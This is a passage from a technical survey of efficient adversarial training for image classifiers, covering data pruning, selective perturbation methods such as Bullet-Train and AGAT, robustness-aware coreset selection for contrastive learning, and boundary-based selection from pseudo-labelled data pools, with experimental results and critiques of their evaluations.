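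The adversarial results are mixed. With a quarter of the images removed, estimated scores gave 50.4% robust accuracy, compared with 52.3% for true scores and 48.0% for random removal. Schmidt and colleagues describe this as a CIFAR-10 experiment, but the same figures appear in the paper by Nieth and colleagues, where the training set is 50,000 artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-10. The images scored to produce the estimates came from a separate set of 100,000, combined with the original CIFAR-10. Because this sample was larger than the training set, the experiment tests whether the estimates are accurate, but not whether they save time.

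With half the images removed, pruning by estimated scores gave 42.1% robust accuracy, below both random removal (45.4%) and pruning by true scores (48.5%). Averaging over neighbours pulls every estimate towards the middle, so unusual images get unremarkable scores. Schmidt and colleagues found the largest errors on images with odd backgrounds or several objects, which are the most important ones to identify with a difficulty score.

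A larger experiment selected 1 million of 2 million artificial images, which is closer to the intended use. Estimation added less than 6% to the computation. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 63.6%, compared with 63.1% for a random million. Nieth and colleagues also list an earlier result of 63.4% for a similar network trained on a million images without such selection, so a gain of this size could easily be chance.

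### Which classes lose the most?

Hard images are concentrated in certain classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lee and colleagues, the bird, cat, deer, dog and frog classes were hard, while aeroplane, car, horse, ship and truck were easy. Removing the hardest images therefore discards mostly animals.

Hard classes already do worse under adversarial training, even without pruning. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training raises clean error much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and improves robustness less for cats and dogs. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes. Lee and colleagues' PGD network, trained on the full data, had a robust accuracy of 67.6% on the five easy classes and 36.0% on the five hard ones.

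One experiment gives reason to suspect that pruning might widen this gap between easy and hard classes. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images overall in TRADES training, robust accuracy rose from 54.1% to 54.6%. When they removed the hardest 10% of each class, it reached only 54.2%. Most of the small gain depended on removing more images from the hard classes, so the network may have become better at the easy classes at the expense of the hard ones. Lee and colleagues report accuracy for the two groups of classes only for label smoothing, which improved both, so the effect of pruning on cats or deer remains unmeasured.

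Balancing the classes helped, however, when Nieth and colleagues removed half of their 2 million artificial images. Without balancing, selecting images by their estimated scores gave 62.3% robust accuracy, worse than random selection. Choosing equal shares from each class raised it to 63.6%.

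## What happens when only part of each batch is attacked?

Selective perturbation attacks only some of the images in each batch and trains on the rest clean. On CIFAR-10, attacking half of the images instead of all of them lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than three points. Bullet-Train, which gives different images different numbers of attack steps, roughly halved training time and lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by one to three points. Two recent papers report that attacking a fifth or a quarter of each batch gives more robustness than attacking all of it, but their baselines, in which every image was attacked, were poorly trained.

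### The mixed loss

For each batch, the algorithm scores the images, selects a share of them, runs PGD on those, and takes one training step on a mixture of attacked and clean images. Ye and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}},y_i)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell(x_i,y_i)$$

Here S is the selected set, B is the batch size and λ sets the weight of the clean loss. The second sum covers the whole batch, so a selected image counts in both its attacked and its clean form. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, use each image only once:

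$$\frac{1}{B}\Big[\sum_{i\in S}\ell(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}},y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\notin S}\ell(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

These losses give the attacked images different amounts of influence. Suppose the attack runs on 32 images in a batch of 128, λ is 1 and every image has the same loss. The attacked images then contribute half of the first loss but a quarter of the second. So two methods could select the same images and still train rather different networks.

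### Robustness on images that never came under attack

Most selective methods choose which images to attack anew in every batch, so an image left clean in one epoch may be attacked in the next. In *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) instead split the data before training, attacked only the first part, and kept the second part clean throughout. On CIFAR-10, they trained with PGD-7 under an L2 perturbation limit of 0.5 and tested with AutoAttack.

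Some experiments attacked only one class during training. Attacking only cats gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, compared with almost zero after ordinary training. Attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Robust accuracy on trucks was 35% after attacking cars but 56% after attacking birds, so similarity between classes doesn't explain the difference. The most helpful classes were generally those that are hardest for an ordinarily trained network, which in CIFAR-10 are animals. Even 2,500 rodent pictures from CIFAR-100, added as an eleventh class and attacked alone, gave 33.3% robust accuracy on the original ten.

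Less robustness spread to other classes when the attack was larger. With an attack limit of 1.0 instead of 0.5, attacking the cat class gave only 12.0% robustness on the other classes, and attacking any single class gave at most 14.1%.

The attacked class always did better than in full adversarial training. Cats, for example, reached 50% instead of 41%. Part of this gain may come from the network tending to predict the attacked class whenever the input is ambiguous, which would make the class look more robust than it is.

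Losch and colleagues also selected individual images, regardless of class. They ranked them by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probabilities are close to equal. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and 0.98 and 0.02 give 0.10. They computed each image's entropy with an ordinary network trained beforehand and averaged it over that network's training epochs. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when they attacked only the images with the highest entropy.

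| Images attacked | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Ideal speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 91.9 | 52.1 | 4.7× |
| 10,000 (20%) | 91.2 | 59.1 | 3.3× |
| 15,000 (30%) | 90.5 | 63.3 | 2.6× |
| 25,000 (50%) | 89.4 | 66.3 | 1.8× |
| 40,000 (80%) | 89.4 | 68.7 | 1.2× |
| 50,000 (100%) | 89.2 | 69.0 | 1× |

The last column comes from counting passes, because Losch and colleagues report no training times. The count excludes the ordinary training run that produces the ranking. If that run lasts as many epochs as the main one, the speed-up from attacking half of the images falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

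The ranking may not be worth doing, because random selection did about as well on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Selecting the lowest-entropy images was clearly worse than either. Using other difficulty scores made little difference. With 5,000 attacked images from CIFAR-100, three different scores gave results between 21.0% and 22.3%. Losch and colleagues suspect that variety among the attacked images matters more than how close they are to the decision boundary.

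Attacking only the hardest tenth of the images reduced robust accuracy to zero on both CIFAR datasets under the more common limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. This looked like catastrophic overfitting, even though the attack had several steps. Using ten smaller steps reduced the problem but did not remove it. Attacking random images or the easiest ones did not cause a collapse.

When few images are attacked, clean accuracy is higher than in full adversarial training, and TRADES can exchange some of that accuracy for robustness. With 5,000 attacked images, TRADES raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 57.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 87.0%.

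Loss weighting mattered more when Losch and colleagues reused a network for another task. They attacked 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, froze the network's features and trained a new classifier on them for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% when every image had the same weight, and 30% when the attacked images together counted as much as the clean ones. With still heavier weights, attacking 30% of the CIFAR-100 images came close to full adversarial training.

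Leaving images unattacked may preserve more robustness than dropping them, but the effect seems to depend on the training setup. Nieth and colleagues lost 8.8 points of robust accuracy when they dropped a random half of the data. Losch and colleagues lost only 2.7 points when they left half unattacked, using almost the same Euclidean limit but a different network and training objective. However, when Dolatabadi and colleagues put the discarded half back as clean images, they gained clean accuracy and lost robustness.

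### Finding boundary examples cheaply

Most selection rules look for images near the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the network's answer. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, sort images into three groups:

- An outlier is an image that the current network misclassifies even without an attack.
- A boundary example is one that the network classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under attack.
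- A robust example is one that the network classifies correctly in both cases.

To see which group matters most, Hua and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and switched off the attack for one group at a time. The baseline, which attacked every image with seven steps, reached 90.6% robust accuracy. No run got above 40% without attacks on boundary examples, while the best run without attacks on robust examples reached 89.2%. The best run without attacks on outliers beat the baseline by one point. They argue that the network can't yet classify outliers correctly, so making them harder serves no purpose.

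They used a ten-step attack to sort the images in this test, but a practical method can't do that without losing most of the saving. The method in *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023) has this problem because it attacks every image in the batch. It then updates the weights using the half of the clean and attacked images with the highest loss. With a 20-step attack, the update is only a small part of the computation, so the method reduced the time for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 by only 2%, from 20,200 seconds to 19,771.

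Some methods save compute by estimating which images are vulnerable before running the attack. In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) test each image with two random changes that need no gradients. One shifts every pixel value by up to 60 brightness steps, and the other draws a few thin lines across the image. They try each one three times and select the images whose predicted class changes. About 30% to 40% of the training set qualifies, and they repeat the selection every four epochs. They train on attacked versions of these images every third iteration and on clean images from the whole dataset in the others.

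On CIFAR-10 with ε = 4/255, the filter cut training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, while robust accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.5%. On MNIST, training was 3.5 times faster and robust accuracy rose by one point. Gupta and Narayan also combined the filter with "free" adversarial training on ImageNet, at ε = 2/255. Training was 1.2 times faster, and the share of attacked images whose correct class was among the network's top five guesses fell from 83.5% to 81.8%.

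It is hard to tell how much the filter contributed, because the paper does not compare its selection with a random subset of the same size. The paper also does not name the attack used in the tests. If the tests used FGSM, as training on CIFAR-10 did, the 86% could conceal catastrophic overfitting.

*Margin and gradient alignment.* Ye and colleagues select images by margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. An image's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the absolute value of its margin. Margins of 0.1, 1 and −5 give weights of 10, 1 and 0.2, so the third image, which the network gets badly wrong, is the least likely to be selected. Their other rule favours images whose clean gradient aligns with the batch's average gradient. Such images may be typical of the batch without being vulnerable to attack, which could explain why this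 rule gained little over random choice.

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) instead uses a separate network to predict which images are easy to attack. When this network ranked CIFAR-10 validation images for further adversarial training, attacking the top 40% was enough to produce what the paper calls competitive gains in robustness.

**Output change under augmentation.** The method of Asante and colleagues is called Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training, or AGAT. It makes a randomly altered copy T(*x*) of each image, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing a patch, and measures how much the class scores *f* change:

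$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(T(x))\|_2}{\|x-T(x)\|_2+\eta}$$

The small constant η prevents division by zero. AGAT attacks the images with the highest values, where the output changes most for a given change in the input.

Asante and colleagues argue that the margin doesn't capture this kind of instability, and prove it with a two-class example. Suppose the correct class has a score of A at the image, and its score drops by *n* for each unit of distance in some direction, while the other class stays at zero. The margin A and the slope *n* can both be arbitrarily large, so a large margin doesn't rule out a steep slope.

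But the network's answer changes only at a distance of A/*n*. If A is 10 and *n* is 50, an attack has to move the image by 0.2, and a smaller attack fails even though the slope is steep. AGAT's score leaves out the margin and the margin rule leaves out the slopes, but *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that uses both. An image is certainly safe if its clean margin is at least ε times the sum of two slopes: the steepest rate at which the correct class's score can change, and the steepest rate for any class.

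A second theorem shows that AGAT's score can't exceed the steepest slope near the image if the altered copy is also nearby. Flipped or shifted copies usually lie far outside the attack's range, so the theorem rarely applies to the scores AGAT uses in practice.

### Bullet-Train: more steps near the boundary

The method of Hua and colleagues varies the number of attack steps instead of either attacking an image fully or leaving it clean. It estimates each image's group from the variance of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the prediction is confident. With three classes, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have a variance of 0.209, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have a variance of 0.004. If the prediction is wrong, the method gives the variance a negative sign.

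Images with negative values are outliers and get no attack steps. To divide the others, the algorithm multiplies a running average of robust accuracy in recent batches by 0.8. It treats that share of the batch, the images with the highest values, as robust examples and the remaining non-outliers as boundary examples. This needs only the clean predictions, which TRADES already computes.

In the main TRADES run, on average 28% of the images were boundary examples and got ten attack steps, 54% were robust examples and got two, and 18% were outliers and got none. The average was therefore 3.88 steps per image instead of ten. Adding one pass for the weight update gives 4.88 passes instead of 11, a speed-up of about 2.3. The measured speed-up was 2.2, on a run that would otherwise have taken 44.8 hours.

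The table gives results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). None of the Bullet-Train runs used attack steps on outliers.

| Objective | Attack steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 10 for every image | 84.9 | 56.6 | 1× |
| TRADES | Boundary 10, robust 2 | 85.9 | 56.4 | 2.2× |
| TRADES | Boundary 10, robust 0 | 87.5 | 52.1 | 2.7× |
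| TRADES | Boundary 3, robust 2 | 86.7 | 55.9 | 3.0× |
| TRADES | 3 for every image | 84.5 | 53.5 | 2.5× |
| TRADES | 2 for every image | 85.4 | 50.6 | 3.0× |
| MART | 10 for every image | 84.2 | 57.4 | 1× |
| MART | Boundary 10, robust 2 | 86.6 | 58.7 | 1.9× |

The runs that give every image two or three steps are useful controls because they save time without selecting images. Bullet-Train was more than five points more robust than the two-step run at the same threefold speed-up.

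The results do not support attacking only boundary examples. Removing the two attack steps given to robust examples lowered robust accuracy by more than four points, while cutting the steps for boundary examples from ten to three lowered it by only about half a point. Many of the examples labeled robust must still have been useful to attack, either because the method had sorted them wrongly or because the model loses robustness on easy images when they are no longer attacked.

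Under a longer attack, PGD-100 with ten restarts, TRADES still scored almost the same with Bullet-Train (54.32%) as without it (54.33%). But in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with AutoAttack, Bullet-Train alone lost 1.2 points with TRADES and 3.1 with MART. The apparent improvement with MART in the table may therefore be partly due to a weak test.

### Can part of a batch beat the whole batch?

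Ye and colleagues attacked 25% of each batch and tested with PGD-40, while Asante and colleagues attacked 20% and tested with PGD-50. Both trained with PGD-10 and ε = 8/255. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with small residual networks.

| Images attacked | Ye and colleagues: clean (%) | Ye and colleagues: robust (%) | Asante and colleagues: clean (%) | Asante and colleagues: robust (%) |
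|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27 | 11.55 | 83.46 | 0.00 |
| All | 78.73 | 38.02 | 73.87 | 36.09 |
| Random | 71.28 | 30.23 | 71.44 | 31.95 |
| Smallest margins favoured | 79.32 | 40.25 | 73.56 | 31.92 |
| AGAT | not tested | not tested | 74.40 | 38.49 |

Each group found that its own rule scored more than two points higher than attacking every image. But the margin rule, which beat random choice by ten points in the first set of tests, did no better than random in the second.

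The full-batch baselines are low, since the same kind of network has reached 52.1% under PGD-20 with better training settings. The clean-trained networks were weak too, at 89.3% and 83.5%, whereas the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training. This suggests that the training schedules were too short or badly tuned. AGAT also beat the full batch on CIFAR-100, by 18.3% to 14.2%, but Li and colleagues reached 25.1% there by attacking every image with MART.

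Random selection also gave a puzzling result, with lower clean accuracy than attacking every image in both columns. Attacking fewer images should make a network more accurate on clean ones, as it did for Losch and colleagues. Something other than the choice of images may have lowered accuracy in these runs. If so, the advantage over random selection is also uncertain.

Ye and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 11.55% for their clean-trained network. A network with no adversarial training should have almost no robustness to a long PGD attack of this size, and the corresponding figure from Asante and colleagues is 0.00%. The test Ye and colleagues used was probably weaker than its description implies, so their other robust accuracies may also be too high.

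The time savings are smaller than the papers suggest. Ye and colleagues report 255.62 minutes for full PGD training and 198.53 for selective training. They describe this as "nearly a 2×" reduction, but it is a 1.29× speed-up. Based on the number of passes, the speed-up should have been almost 3×, so selection or some other overhead must have used up most of the saving.

| Method, attacking 20% where selective | CIFAR-10 (minutes) | CIFAR-100 (minutes) | Tiny-ImageNet (minutes) |
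|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 3.3 | 8.1 | 64.7 |
| Attack every image | 18.7 | 36.6 | 230.2 |
| Margin rule | 99.9 | 100.1 | 403.1 |
| AGAT | 16.1 | 16.0 | 114.0 |

In Asante and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, the margin rule was about five times slower than attacking every example. Computing a margin takes only one forward pass, so the slowdown probably comes from an inefficient implementation.

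AGAT was 1.16 times faster than full-batch training on CIFAR-10 but 2.3 times faster on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number and size of training images, and AGAT took 16 minutes on both. The difference comes entirely from full-batch training, which took twice as long on CIFAR-100 for no stated reason. If it had taken 18.7 minutes, as it did on CIFAR-10, AGAT would have saved about 15% of the time on CIFAR-100 instead of the reported 56.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, AGAT was about twice as fast. There are no times for random selection, which would require no scoring.

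### Why AutoAttack matters for these methods

Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but give no results for it, and Asante and colleagues report only PGD. The lack of results from stronger attacks is a particular concern because related methods, which attack every image but give boundary examples more weight in the loss, have seemed robust under PGD and then failed stronger tests.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj et al., 2021) examined GAIRAT, a reweighting method that counts how many PGD steps are needed to fool the network on each image and gives more weight to images that need few. GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 was 53.8%, seven points above ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the network's class scores by ten inside the attack, which leaves its predictions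 unchanged but gives the attack a more useful gradient. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%. This is below the 46.7% that ordinary adversarial training reached under the original attack, which was stronger against the ordinary network than the scaled one.

Kanai and colleagues found the same pattern in several methods of this kind. Most were more robust than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but less robust in the worst case across AutoAttack's component attacks. To find out why, the researchers plotted the margins of the training images. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups, difficult images with margins near zero and easy images with large margins. The weighted methods produced a single group near zero, because they shrank the margins of easy images without enlarging those of difficult ones. This left the easy images more vulnerable to attack.

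They address this by switching to a different loss for images with small margins. In an idealised model of training, this loss eventually makes margins twice as large as the usual loss does, whatever the weights. It improved robustness under AutoAttack but saves no time, because training still attacks every image.

Selective perturbation could shrink margins in the same way, since it attacks easy images weakly or not at all. Bullet-Train lost four points without its two steps on robust examples, which fits this explanation. Ye et al. and Asante et al. do not attack the unselected images, so PGD results alone are weak evidence that their networks are as robust as networks trained with every image attacked.

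### Boundary examples are not the same as hard ones

The case for attacking boundary examples is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the hardest images late in training can improve robustness, because the two groups differ. A boundary example is one that the network gets right unless it is attacked, while the hardest images are those it keeps getting wrong over many epochs. Many of these are probably outliers in Hua and colleagues' terms. The groups overlap somewhat, because an image that the network gets wrong under attack in every epoch can be both a boundary example and hard by a score that counts those failures.

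The evidence from the two approaches agrees on outliers. Hua and colleagues could leave them unattacked on MNIST without harm. The method of Mendonça and colleagues does the opposite by seeking out high-loss images. When it kept only 20% of the images in CIFAR-10 tests by Asante and colleagues, clean accuracy fell to 44.7% and robust accuracy to 29.5%. The margin rule of Ye and colleagues largely avoids this problem by giving badly misclassified images a low weight.

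Removing an image can also affect accuracy differently from weakening or skipping the attack on it. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Bullet-Train stops attacking outliers but still trains on their clean versions, and its clean accuracy rose by a point with TRADES. Among easy images, removing those with the lowest loss did the most damage in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues, whereas Bullet-Train cut the attack on most easy images to two steps with almost no loss of accuracy under PGD.

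## How are examples selected when there are no labels or a large pool of extra data?

Scores such as the loss and the margin need a correct label for every image. Without labels, a selection method can instead measure how much an attack changes the network's output. On CIFAR-10, this made robust training on unlabelled images about three times faster but lowered robust accuracy by one or two points. In another setting, a model labels a large pool of extra images. Training on a well-chosen fifth of such a pool gave nearly the same robustness as training on all of it, but most of the speedup came from stopping training earlier.

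### Learning robust features without labels

Contrastive learning makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. It trains the network to give the two copies similar outputs and to give different images different ones. If *a* and *b* are the outputs for the two copies, the loss for *a* is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,b)/t}}{\sum_{c\ne a}e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,c)/t}}$$

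Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, *t* is a constant, and the sum runs over every other output in the batch, including *b*. Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) attacks both copies to raise this loss, then trains on the attacked and clean pairs. Suppose *t* is 0.5, the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, and two unrelated images have similarities of 0.1 and 0.3 to *a*. The loss is 0.41. If an attack lowers the similarity between the two copies to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.11.

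The trained network still has to be turned into a classifier. The method that takes the least compute is to freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its features, using a labelled dataset that may differ from the one used for pre-training.

Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) is slow because it needs many epochs. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with a five-step attack, which took 42.8 hours. Ordinary PGD training of the same network took 5.2 hours.

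### Robustness-aware coreset selection

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), starts from a measure of robustness that needs no labels. The representational divergence of an image is the largest change in the network's output *h* that an attack can cause:

$$\mathrm{RD}(x;\theta)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(h_\theta(x'),\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

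This has the same form as the TRADES penalty, and D is again usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence. RCS looks for the subset S that would most reduce the total divergence on a small set U of unlabelled validation images. Like GLISTER, it replaces full training on S with one gradient step:

$$\min_{S}\ \sum_{x\in U}\mathrm{RD}\big(x;\ \theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L(S;\theta)\big)$$

L is the contrastive loss on the subset and η is the learning rate. The search works on whole batches:

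1. Attack the training images and compute the loss gradient of each batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence on the validation images.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest inner product with the validation gradient.
4. Take a trial step on that batch, using a copy of the network, and repeat from step 2 until the subset is full.

This takes 98 batch gradients and 19 validation gradients for 50,000 images in batches of 512 and a subset fraction of 20%. RCS also uses the usual shortcuts: it uses gradients for only the last part of the network, attacks with three steps instead of five during selection, and reselects every 20 epochs after a 100-epoch warm start.

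The theoretical guarantee for RCS is weak. To prove that greedy search works well, Xu and colleagues add a constant σ to the objective for every selected example. They prove that each example then contributes a gain between 1 and 2σ − 1, and that greedy search reaches at least a fraction 1 − exp(−1/(2σ − 1)) of the best possible value. But the bounds on each example's gain also imply that any subset of the right size achieves at least 1/(2σ − 1) of the best possible gain, which is a larger fraction. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer greedy search to random selection, and the evidence for RCS comes from experiments.

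### How much robustness does RCS keep?

The table gives results for ACL on CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

| Images used after the warm start | Hours | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 |
| Random 5% | 6.5 | 67.5 | 23.0 |
| RCS 5% | 7.6 | 72.6 | 32.5 |
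| Random 10% | 8.3 | 70.7 | 27.2 |
| RCS 10% | 9.3 | 74.7 | 34.3 |
| Random 20% | 11.8 | 72.0 | 29.9 |
| RCS 20% | 13.0 | 76.0 | 37.2 |

RCS beat random selection by more than seven points at every subset size, and random selection still trailed when given more time. With a 300-epoch warm start, a random 20% subset took 18.7 hours and reached 31.6%, which was below the 5% RCS subset. For DynACL, a stronger version of ACL that gradually weakens the random alterations, a 20% RCS subset reached 44.3% and the full data reached 45.1%. The results do not include a full-data run cut to about 13 hours for comparison.

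ACL with FGSM, a single-step attack, took 21.7 hours and ended with 0.0% robust accuracy and 86.7% clean accuracy, which looks like catastrophic overfitting.

The features also transferred well to other datasets. Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, then fitted a linear classifier on attacked STL-10 images. Under FAB, the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks in this test, ACL reached 24.6% accuracy with all the data, 25.6% with a 10% subset chosen by RCS and 22.7% with a random 10%. DynACL reached 26.8%, 26.0% and 21.4% respectively.

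RCS tended to select images with complicated backgrounds, and its subsets were almost evenly balanced between classes even though it uses no labels. With a 20% subset, reselecting every 10 epochs instead of every 50 raised robust accuracy from 35.5% to 38.2%.

The largest dataset was ImageNet-1K, with more than a million training images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Xu and colleagues estimated that ACL on all of it would take 650 hours on four graphics cards, so they did not run it. With a 5% subset, RCS took 112 hours and random selection took 94, which implies that the warm start took about 65 hours. After linear fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images, RCS gave 22.5% robust accuracy and random selection gave 15.9%. The choice of pre-training images mattered much less when adversarial fine-tuning then updated the whole network. RCS gave 52.2%, random selection gave 50.1%, and ordinary contrastive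 learning with no attacks gave 49.7%.

RCS also works with labelled data if an ordinary adversarial loss replaces the contrastive one. On CIFAR-10, it matched the robust accuracy of gradient matching under PGD-20 and took about a fifth to a quarter less time. In supervised PGD training on the small ImageNet images, using a 20% RCS subset cut training time from 342 hours on the full data to 122 hours. After adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 59.7% with the full data, 58.1% with RCS and 56.5% with random selection.

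### Selecting from a pool that a model has labelled

Semi-supervised adversarial training adds unlabelled images to a labelled dataset because extra data can make a network more robust. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proposed a two-stage version in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. First, an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images predicts a class, called a pseudo-label, for each unlabelled image. Adversarial training then uses the pseudo-labels alongside the real labels.

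Pools of extra data can be far larger than the original dataset, so attacking every image to reselect during training is impractical. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) use the classifier that produces the pseudo-labels to select images once, before adversarial training starts. They look for images near the decision boundary, as do most methods that attack only part of each batch.

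The simplest rule selects the images with the least confident predictions, but networks are often overconfident. The best method tested uses the network's latent space, the features computed just before its final layer. It divides the pool into clusters with *k*-means, which places *k* centres to minimise the squared distances from points to their nearest centre. It then scores each image by subtracting the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest, and gives priority to low scores. An image at distances 4.0 and 4.2 scores 0.2 and probably lies between two clusters, while one at distances 1.0 and 6.0 scores 5.0 and lies well inside its own. Because the method never runs an attack, selecting from a million images took less than an hour.

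Training only on boundary images led to overfitting, so the selected subset also contains random images from the rest of the pool. The boundary share β has to be tuned. On CIFAR-10, with 200,000 images selected from a pool of a million, the best value was 0.4, or 80,000 boundary images and 120,000 random ones. On SVHN, with about 53,000 images selected from 531,000, the best value was 0.6. Larger subsets generally needed a smaller boundary share.

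Ghosh and colleagues tested the method with TRADES on wide residual networks. For CIFAR-10, the extra data was either 500,000 real images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection or a million images generated by a diffusion model. For SVHN, it was either 531,000 real images or a million generated ones. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with training hours in brackets. The attack limit was about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and about half that on SVHN.

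| Dataset and pool | No extra images | Random 20% of pool | *k*-means 20% of pool | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real | 49.2% (10.7) | 54.2% (14.3) | 57.8% (14.8) | 58.6% (28.5) |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 49.2% (10.7) | 54.2% (14.3) | 57.2% (15.3) | 58.4% (57.1) |
| SVHN, real | 68.3% (2.6) | 73.2% (3.3) | 75.1% (3.9) | 75.3% (8.4) |
| SVHN, generated | 68.3% (2.6) | 74.0% (3.3) | 75.3% (4.2) | 75.2% (17.4) |

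Selecting by *k*-means came within about a point of using the whole pool and beat random selection by one to four points. Using 10% of the real pool was enough to reach 75.2% on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it gave 55.3%, more than three points below the result with the whole pool.

On ResNet-18, the method beat random selection by 0.9 points under PGD when selecting 20% of the real CIFAR-10 pool, compared with 3.2 points on the wider network. Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19. Selecting 10% of the extra images gave 56% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for random selection and 58% for using all the extra images. But the test set had only about 170 images, so the three-point advantage over random selection is about five images.

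### Where the time saving comes from

An epoch in these experiments is always 50,000 images, whatever the size of the pool, so discarding four-fifths of the pool doesn't shorten an epoch. Training on the selected subsets was faster on CIFAR-10 because it stopped after 100 epochs, while training on the whole pool lasted 200 epochs with real images and 400 with generated ones.

Ghosh and colleagues also stopped whole-pool training at epoch 100. It reached 57.6% with the real pool and 55.9% with the generated one, while the selected subsets reached 57.8% and 57.2%. Selection therefore gained 0.2 and 1.3 points for about the same amount of training. Stopping early provided most of the time saving without discarding any data.

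Training on the whole pool also gave better results when the learning rate fell smoothly to the end of training instead of dropping in steps. Robust accuracy after the full 200 or 400 epochs was then 59.8% with real images and 59.9% with generated ones, two to three points above the selected subsets in the table.

Selection is still useful when storage is limited. At epoch 100, a random fifth of the real pool did more than three points worse than the whole pool, but the fifth selected with *k*-means did no worse.

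### Generating boundary images directly

Selecting from generated images wastes the time taken to generate the discarded ones. Generating one million images took 3.9 hours, so 100 million would take more than 16 days at the same rate. Ghosh and colleagues therefore adjust the diffusion model to generate boundary images directly.

A diffusion model learns by adding random noise to real images and predicting what it added. The adjusted training loss is

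$$L_{\text{diffusion}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_2(\hat{x})-d_1(\hat{x})\big]$$

The first term is the usual prediction error, which keeps the images realistic. In the second term, *x̂* is a noisy image after one denoising step, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are its distances to the nearest and second-nearest cluster centres. This time the clusters come from the labelled images, since there is no pool yet. Lowering the second term pushes the generated images towards the space between clusters. After about 15 epochs of fine-tuning, the adjusted model generates the boundary share and the original model generates the rest.

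With 200,000 images, guided generation gave 57.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as selecting that many from a pool of a million. The total time, including generation and selection, was 15.7 hours, compared with 19.1 hours for selecting from the pool and 61.0 hours for using all of it. Too much fine-tuning made the images hard to recognise and less varied, which lowered robustness.

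An earlier method guides the diffusion model in the opposite direction, pushing images of different classes apart (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2022, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*). The paper analyses two classes centred at μ and −μ, with generated examples centred at *c*μ and −*c*μ. Its theorem requires a number of generated examples proportional to 1/*c*, so doubling the separation halves the number required. The classifier in this analysis is a straight boundary estimated by averaging examples. Its direction is easier to estimate from widely separated examples, which also get fewer wrong pseudo-labels.

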